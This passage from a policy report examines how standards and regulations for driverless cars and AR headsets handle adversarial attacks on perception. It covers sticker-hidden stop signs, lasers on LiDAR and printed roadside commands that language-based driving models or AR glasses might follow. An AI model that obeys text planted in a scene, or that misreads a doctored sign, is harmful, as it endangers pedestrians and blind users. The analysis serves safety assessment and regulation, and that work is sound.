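Hawkins's example has no attacker. Its closest requirement is that the detector handle obscured and damaged signs, but meeting it is little evidence that the detector can handle stickers designed to deceive it. Accidental damage, like random noise in the toy classifier, is much less effective at causing errors than a deliberate change. A detector might read a sign with a tenth of its face covered by leaves but miss one with a smaller, optimised patch.

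Haze is also much easier to test than stickers. It varies along a single scale, so a tester can increase it step by step until the detector fails. There are far too many possible stickers to test them this way.

ISO/PAS 8800 nonetheless gives developers reasons to consider attacks. According to Hawkins, it calls for test cases based on best practice, including "error guessing based on knowledge or experience". Researchers have published sticker attacks since 2017, so an experienced tester would have good reason to try some. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that developers should derive requirements partly from weaknesses they discover once the system is in use. A successful attack on a car already on sale would reveal such a weakness. An assessor could use either point to ask for attack tests, though a developer could argue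 that another team handles security.

### Adding a hidden stop sign

The following extension is illustrative and does not come from Hawkins or any of the standards. It adds one hazard to the example, in which stickers hide a stop sign and the car drives into a junction without stopping.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At any stop sign with stickers on it that a human driver can still read, the car stops on at least 99% of approaches at up to 30 mph |
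| Attacker assumed | Can print any pattern and cover a fifth of the sign; owns the same model of car and can test on it; does not know the detector's weights; cannot alter the car or its map |
| Attacks left to other claims | Removed or covered signs, projectors, lasers |
| Evidence | Drives past altered signs, attacks by an independent team, certified accuracy where the stickers fit the proof, a map of stop signs |
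| Remaining gap | Untried patterns, signs missing from the map, later software updates |

In the drives, the car's own software would control the brakes throughout each approach. If the car stopped on all of 300 independent approaches to one altered sign, the testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate for that sign in those conditions was below 1%. The usual result in the four-car test was three failed attacks in a row, which by the same calculation is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 63%.

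Even 300 approaches with one pattern don't show how the detector would respond to a different one. An independent team with full access to the detector's weights should therefore try to defeat it. This access makes the team stronger than the assumed attacker, so if the team finds no working pattern after months of searching, an ordinary attacker will probably struggle too. Because this result reflects only one team's effort, the safety argument should state how long the team searched and what it tried.

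A map of stop sign locations may be the best protection, because a sticker does not affect it. The car can use the map to stop even if its camera detects nothing. A memory of detected signs would also help, if the camera had detected the sign at least once.

Suppose the map contains 98% of stop signs, and a sticker hides a sign from the camera on half of all approaches. If the attacker picks signs at random, the car fails to stop on 1% of approaches, which just satisfies a claim that it stops on 99% of them. But an attacker who knows which signs are missing from the map, perhaps temporary ones at roadworks, succeeds half the time. The claim therefore has to hold at every stop sign, not just on average, so the carmaker could not make it with this map.

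### Why a success rate is not a probability of harm

An attack's published success rate is hard to use in the vehicle's safety calculation the way engineers use a part's failure rate, partly because most published rates count frames, and errors in successive frames are correlated. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 20% of frames, and the car drives through only if it misses the sign in 100 frames in a row. The chance that it drives through is about 1 in 10⁷⁰ if the frames are independent, but 20% if the sticker hides the sign completely on one approach in five and has no effect on the others.

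Attackers can also choose when to attack, so engineers can't estimate the risk as they would for an ordinary hazard, by multiplying the chance of failure under certain conditions by how often those conditions occur. Suppose a sticker works only when the sun is low behind the sign, which is true of 2% of approaches. If 200 cars with the same software pass at random times, about four will miss the sign. But if the attacker puts the sticker up just before sunset and removes it an hour later, all of the cars that pass in that hour could miss it.

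The hardest number to find is how often anyone will try:

expected collisions = attacked approaches × chance that the car fails to stop × chance that failing to stop causes a collision

Tests can estimate the chance that the car fails to stop, and traffic data can help estimate the chance of a collision. Nobody has reliable data on how many approaches will involve an attack. The crash investigations described earlier attributed no crash to an adversarial input, but past rates are a poor guide to future ones. Unlike fog, attacks could become more common within days of someone publishing a pattern that works, because others could copy it.

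Whether a car meets the earlier limit of one missed sign per million miles depends almost entirely on how often cars encounter attacked signs, which nobody knows. Under that limit, a car that drives 150,000 miles in its lifetime is allowed an average of 0.15 missed signs. If every car encounters one attacked sign, and the attack works half the time, that adds 0.5 missed signs per car, more than three times the allowance. If only one car in 1,000 ever encounters such a sign, the attack adds 0.0005, which is negligible.

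ISO/SAE 21434 avoids the problem by defining risk in terms of impact and "attack feasibility", meaning how easy the attack is to carry out. Feasibility ratings need regular review because an attack can become easier once someone has developed it. McAfee's researchers needed trial and error to arrive at their piece of tape, but copying it would have been easy.

A safety case has to keep attack ratings separate from failure rates, because a rating of "high feasibility, severe impact" cannot be added to a limit of one missed sign in 100,000. The claim about the stickered sign does this by assuming that the attack takes place and stating how often the car must still stop, which testers can measure. The carmaker then has to decide and defend how much protection is enough without knowing how often attacks occur.

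### Standards for the whole automated vehicle

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design, testing and operation of vehicles with automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, which makes perception models part of the vehicle's wider safety case. ISO/TS 5083 also has more links to cybersecurity than its 2020 predecessor, and includes a section on cybersecurity monitoring while vehicles are in use. Monitoring could help when a sign has been hidden from the detector. If several cars fail to detect a stop sign that is on their map, the operator can send someone to look at it.

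UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600 and now in its third edition, is a standard for building and evaluating safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The safety case must address the vehicle's ability to sense and interpret its surroundings. UL requires a security plan and lists some security issues particular to autonomous vehicles, but leaves other security details to other standards. Its scope includes foreseeable abuse and "physical attacks (e.g., physical sensor damage)". Of these official scopes, this comes closest to mentioning a sign altered with stickers, although UL's example is damage to the car.

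*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complementary, and considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient on their own for levels 3 to 5. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO/TS 5083 is meant for driver assistance, so most of the production cars in the sign tests would fall outside both. ISO 21448 applies from level 1 upwards, but it excludes cybersecurity threats.

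### Should there be a pass mark?

The official scopes of these documents set no minimum level of robustness against attack. The thresholds of 95% and 0.90 are Hawkins's own examples. In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so it asks developers to build an argument for each project. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

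A single pass mark would be too strict for some vehicles and too lenient for others, because a car with a reliable map can tolerate a weaker sign detector than a car without one. A fixed set of test stickers would also go out of date quickly, and developers could train their models to recognise those stickers without making the models resistant to new ones. With a written argument, an assessor can at least see what the developer assumed, and whether they considered an attacker at all.

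A sound process can also catch errors that a robustness score would miss, such as the gap in Uber's specification. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report a model's known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole system. If Uber had properly followed a similar rule, someone might have noticed the gap.

The disadvantage is that developers choose the claim, the tests and the threshold themselves. Two carmakers could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and sell cars with very different resistance to stickers, and a buyer would have no way to compare them. ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this has not been done for level 3 systems, and Hawkins gives no figures for this step.

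It is also harder to argue that driving models that use language are safe. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tries to build a safety argument about delayed steering and finds ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles. A requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames would also not be enough to show that a model is safe if it reads a roadside placard correctly and then follows its instructions.

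Cybersecurity standards do not currently fill the gap. HORIBA MIRA's *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes the testing requirements in ISO/SAE 21434 as "very high-level". A planned technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, is meant to provide more guidance but will not contain binding requirements.

A compromise would be to standardise the test without setting a pass mark. Carmakers would report how many approaches they tested, at what speeds, how much access the attack team had and how long it worked. Buyers and assessors could then compare cars, and the attack team could keep inventing new patterns.

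ISO could add something like this, because it marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has started work on new editions of ISO/TS 5083 and ISO 21448. The listed scope of the new ISO 21448 still excludes cybersecurity threats.

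## What regulators require of driverless cars and AR headsets

Industry standards are voluntary, but carmakers must obey the law wherever they sell cars. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. These rules require manufacturers to produce a safety case, but makers of AR headsets do not need one.

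### One set of rules under two treaties

Countries coordinate their vehicle rules under two treaties, so WP.29 approved two texts with the same technical core. One is UN Regulation 185 and the other is Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how their legal effects differ:

| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
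| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | None until a country puts it into national law |
| Who reviews the safety case | A government approval authority | Depends on national law |
| Position in early December 2026 | Waiting for the end of an objection period | Established, with national decisions to follow |

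The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it does not intend to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* estimated that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

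The GTR has no such date. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA explains that each member should start its national process for adopting some or all of the text. A member that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

Both texts apply to automated driving from level 3 upwards, so they cover robotaxis but not driver assistance. This excludes Tesla's FSD and most of the production cars in the sign tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon after adoption.

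### What a manufacturer has to show

A company seeking approval for a robotaxi needs a safety management system, the set of procedures and responsibilities it uses to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. To assess this system, auditors examine the company rather than the car. The system also covers suppliers, so a company that buys its sign detector must pass its safety requirements on to the supplier.

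The company then writes a safety case, which must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". Proposed guidance in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents, treats this driver as a general concept and lets the manufacturer choose the method of comparison. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objects that the standard lacks objective measurement criteria. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants stricter oversight, also asks for objective criteria.

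An independent reviewer must assess the safety case, but the Alliance points out that the draft GTR does not specify whether that reviewer must come from outside the company. An internal reviewer would know the system better but might share the developers' assumptions about which attacks are too unlikely to matter.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The company must show that its simulations are credible, and the draft GTR also covers the qualifications of the people who run them. An authority can also run confirmatory tests. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), assessors may base their scenarios on the system's description and the claims in the safety case. They can also test the system outside the conditions it was designed for.

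After launch, the company must notify the authorities promptly of critical events and report periodically on wider trends. The vehicles must also store safety data. The NTSB used such data in Tempe to trace how a wrong label affected the braking.

In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The drafters deliberately avoided a long list of pass/fail requirements.

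### Where an altered sign fits in

Several general duties apply to the results of attacks, although they do not mention attacks. Under the draft GTR, an ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions" and the system must comply with traffic rules. A car that drives past a stop sign because stickers kept it from recognising the sign still breaks a traffic rule. It also falls short of a careful human driver, who would recognise the sign despite the stickers. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian because a laser interferes with its LiDAR falls short in the same way, because the laser does not hide the pedestrian from a human driver.

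It is less clear whether a manufacturer must prepare for such attacks before selling the car. The safety case must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the Alliance complains that the draft does not explain how to judge foreseeability or how many scenarios are enough. An assessor could argue that sticker attacks have been foreseeable since researchers published them in 2017. A manufacturer could reply that no investigator has attributed a crash to one, and that most published attacks failed on the four production cars Wang and colleagues tested.

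The rules on foreseeable misuse probably do not settle whether regulations cover attacks such as stickers on road signs, because a stranger who puts a sticker on a sign is not using the car. Inside Global Tech's example of a safeguard is disabling the manual controls while the ADS is driving, which protects against an occupant's mistake or interference.

Inside Global Tech also reports that systems must include cybersecurity and software-update capabilities. But a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes reportable incidents in terms of threats to a "safety relevant ECU", an electronic control unit that a vehicle's safety depends on. A sticker that fools object recognition leaves every control unit working normally, so under a narrow reading, a manufacturer might have to report a successful sticker attack only if it led to a crash or another reportable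 event.

Neither instrument appears to include a specific test for deceptive inputs. NHTSA's outline of the draft GTR lists driving performance, interaction with users, the management system, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but no test against deliberate deception. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) mentions simulation, confirmatory testing and reporting thresholds, but not altered signs, projected images or lasers. Both documents describe drafts, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the changes in the final weeks before the vote were mostly editorial.

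An assessor could still ask for such a test. If a manufacturer claims that its car stops at damaged and defaced signs, the assessor can put stickers on a sign and check. The assessor has less to check when a manufacturer makes no claim about altered signs, which gives manufacturers an incentive to avoid making one.

### Instructions from people at the roadside

The UK has proposed guidance that could make written attacks more important. It suggests that an ADS should have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents, such as an order to pull over or avoid a road. Agents might give these instructions with lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. The requirement is sensible because police officers sometimes have to overrule the usual signs and signals.

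But it also means a car may need to act on signs that are not part of the permanent road layout. The car would have to tell a genuine police sign from a stranger's printed command, like those Burbano and colleagues tested, and the summary of the UK's proposal does not explain how.

The proposal lets a manufacturer get around the problem by using remote intervention or letting the agent drive the car, and a level 3 car can hand control to the person in the driver's seat. A remote operator could question an officer's apparent instruction to drive into a crowded crossing. But this takes time, and an attacker could make a car stop repeatedly while it waits for an answer.

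### Work since the June vote

Regulators are discussing how to apply the rules to AI. In October 2026 Japan proposed studying systems in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan's concerns include limited insight into the model's decisions and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Both problems would make an attack harder to recognise afterwards.

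The Netherlands proposed a separate management system for AI, covering data, model development, testing and changes. The proposal would regulate manufacturers' processes rather than set AI test procedures for particular products. It could make manufacturers more likely to look for weaknesses, but it would not require them to test against the same attacks.

The UN group on cybersecurity and software updates also plans to review the GTR's cybersecurity provisions. In September it invited members to consider a general update to the threat list in UN Regulation 155 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). That list would be an obvious place to add altered signs and attacks on LiDAR.

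### The threat list in UN Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity in both ordinary and driverless cars. All new cars in the EU have had to comply with it since July 2024. To show compliance, a manufacturer first has an authority assess its cybersecurity management system and issue a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each type of vehicle.

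To get that approval, the manufacturer must identify the vehicle's critical parts, assess the risks, choose protections and test whether they work. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The manufacturer must also monitor attacks after launch and report to the authority at least once a year.

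Annex 5 lists the threats that every assessment must consider. Most involve servers, communication channels, software updates or the vehicle's own data and code. Some come closer to the attacks on object recognition:

| Threat | Position in Regulation 155 |
|---|---|
| False satellite-positioning messages | Listed as an example of spoofed messages |
| False messages from other vehicles | Listed |
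| Manipulating what a sensor measures | Listed, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor |
| Laser aimed at a LiDAR | Not listed by name, but similar to the magnet |
| Sticker on a sign, projected pedestrian, written command | Not listed by name |

The list therefore covers some manipulation of sensors, but not explicitly manipulation of the scene. A magnet or a laser interferes with the sensor's measurement. If a sign has stickers on it, the camera still records it accurately, and the error occurs when the detector interprets the image.

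Despite the omission, a manufacturer must still consider stickers, because the regulation also requires it to assess "any other relevant risk". A narrow reading could still exclude them, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A stop sign is not such a component, although a LiDAR is, as are the camera and computer that process the sign's image.

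Even a manufacturer that includes sticker attacks in its risk assessment might not have to test against them. If it cites the failed attacks in the four-car study and rates the attack as difficult and the risk as low, the authority would probably concentrate its sample on something else, such as remote access to the brakes. This could be a reasonable use of limited testing time, but results from other manufacturers' cars are weak evidence about the new one.

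The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together EU governments, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, identified 107 risks from connected and automated vehicles and ranked 14 of them as top risks. It considers the systems that process data and make decisions among the most critical. Its assessment could give an approval authority a reason to ask about attacks on perception, but it does not add a test to Regulation 155.

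### Why the EU AI Act does not fill the gap directly

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other law to naming the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "adversarial examples", which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. That description fits a patch that hides a pedestrian and, arguably, a sign that redirects a driving model.

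Yet Article 15 applies to cars only indirectly. The Act exempts AI in products that certain older EU laws regulate, including the laws on vehicle approval, from most of its requirements, and amends those laws instead. When the Commission writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15.

A carmaker therefore cannot break Article 15 by selling a car that is easy to fool. The Commission would first have to add a similar requirement to vehicle law, for example by requiring adversarial testing in the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. But it only has to "take into account" Article 15, so it could decide that Regulation 155 and a safety case are enough.

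The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028. The delay makes little difference to carmakers, because those duties were not going to apply to them directly.

A good argument for this arrangement is that a vehicle authority can assess the detector together with the map, the other sensors and the brakes, whereas a separate AI assessment might require a robust detector in a car that does not need one. The risk is that each body of law leaves adversarial attacks on cars to the other. The AI Act names adversarial examples but leaves cars to vehicle law, where Regulation 155 does not name them.

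### The United States and China

In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA generally acts after the vehicles are on the road. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in force as of May 2026. NHTSA does require companies to report certain crashes, including some that involve driver assistance. In 2026 it sought to renew this requirement for three years with streamlined reporting rules.

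NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until at least July 2027. The proposed chapters include ones on safety cases, roadworks, testing and remote assistance, but none has cybersecurity or deliberate attacks in its title. The testing chapter could still cover them.

American law makes the UN approach difficult to copy. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, and the Alliance argues that NHTSA has no power to approve a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. A fixed test would fit this system better. NHTSA could, for instance, require a car to stop on 99 of 100 approaches to a specified set of altered signs. Manufacturers would know what the test required, but they could train their detectors on those particular signs.

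In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported, and another 20% somewhat supported, a simpler "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as human drivers do. Even without a simulated attack, such a test would reveal detectors that perform badly on ordinary signs, and the signs a detector recognizes poorly are also the easiest to hide from it.

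China's representative told UN regulators in January 2026 that the national regulation would build on the draft GTR and add further provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. The detailed test procedures determine how much either will require on deceptive inputs.

### AR headsets and glasses

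A company can usually sell an AR headset in the EU without asking an authority to approve it. Two specialised standards deal with the safety of such devices, but both are voluntary:

- UL 8400, published in 2023, covers equipment for virtual, augmented and mixed reality. It deals with electrical and battery hazards, and with the effects of wearing the device, such as flicker, harmful light and physical strain.
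- ISO/IEC 5927, published in 2024, gives guidance on setting up and using AR and virtual-reality systems safely. Its concerns include what happens to people while they are immersed in virtual content.

These standards address the risk of a headset overheating, making its wearer feel sick or distracting them from a staircase. Neither requires a test of whether the headset still recognises the staircase when someone has put a misleading notice beside it.

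The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers risks to consumers that more specific EU laws do not. Manufacturers have to analyse the risks of their products and keep technical documentation. Where the product requires it, they must consider protection against "external influences, including malicious third parties", if these could affect safety. They must also consider functions that learn or make predictions.

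This wording could cover both an app that hides a hazard and a printed notice that makes AI glasses describe a road as clear. But the regulation sets no test or acceptable error rate. Meta and Be My Eyes already tell users not to rely on their AI for mobility or crossing roads, and a manufacturer might conclude that such a warning is enough.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including headsets and many of the apps that run on them, but excludes cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-safety law. Most of its requirements take effect in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, protect data and commands from unauthorised changes, test security regularly, and take care when they use components from other companies.

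That last duty is directly relevant to the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, in which a malicious software library made a legitimate app give false answers. An app developer who included such a library without checking it could break the law. The printed notice is a harder case because the camera captures it as an ordinary part of the scene, and it changes no software. A manufacturer could treat the model's tendency to follow the notice as a vulnerability, but the Act does not specifically require tests for this.

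Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This rule should produce a quick report if criminals spread a malicious AR library. It is less likely to produce one if a single misleading notice at a crossing causes AR glasses to give a wrong answer, unless someone works out why.

The AI Act adds few requirements for most AR devices. AI glasses that describe a street are not normally high-risk systems, so Article 15 does not apply to them. Some glasses may use the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must carry out adversarial testing. But that testing is meant to find large-scale, systemic risks, so a model could pass it and still give a blind user a false description of a kerb.

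The table compares a driverless car with an AR headset for consumers:

| | Driverless car under UN Regulations 155 and 185 | Driverless car in the US | AR headset in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Yes, from an approval authority | No, the manufacturer certifies compliance | Usually no |
| Evidence | Management systems, safety case, driving tests, cybersecurity assessment | Compliance with general vehicle standards | Product risk analysis, plus a cybersecurity assessment from December 2027 |
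| Duty to report | Critical events, wider trends, yearly cybersecurity monitoring | Certain crashes | Serious accidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities |
| Required test of recognition under attack | No specific test found in the available outlines | None in federal standards | None |

The first column describes the position once Regulation 185 takes effect. Regulation 155 already applies.

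The lighter rules for AR are partly justified. A driverless car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to any risk, while a headset mainly endangers its wearer, who can take it off. A full safety case for every AR device would also be excessive, because many are used for games or simple instructions.

This reasoning is weaker for glasses marketed to blind people, who may have no quick way to check an answer. The EU could ask for more evidence depending on a product's intended use, so that a device sold for reading medicine labels would need tests with misleading text, but one sold for games would not. Companies might respond by advertising fewer uses, in which case regulators would also have to consider how people actually use the glasses.
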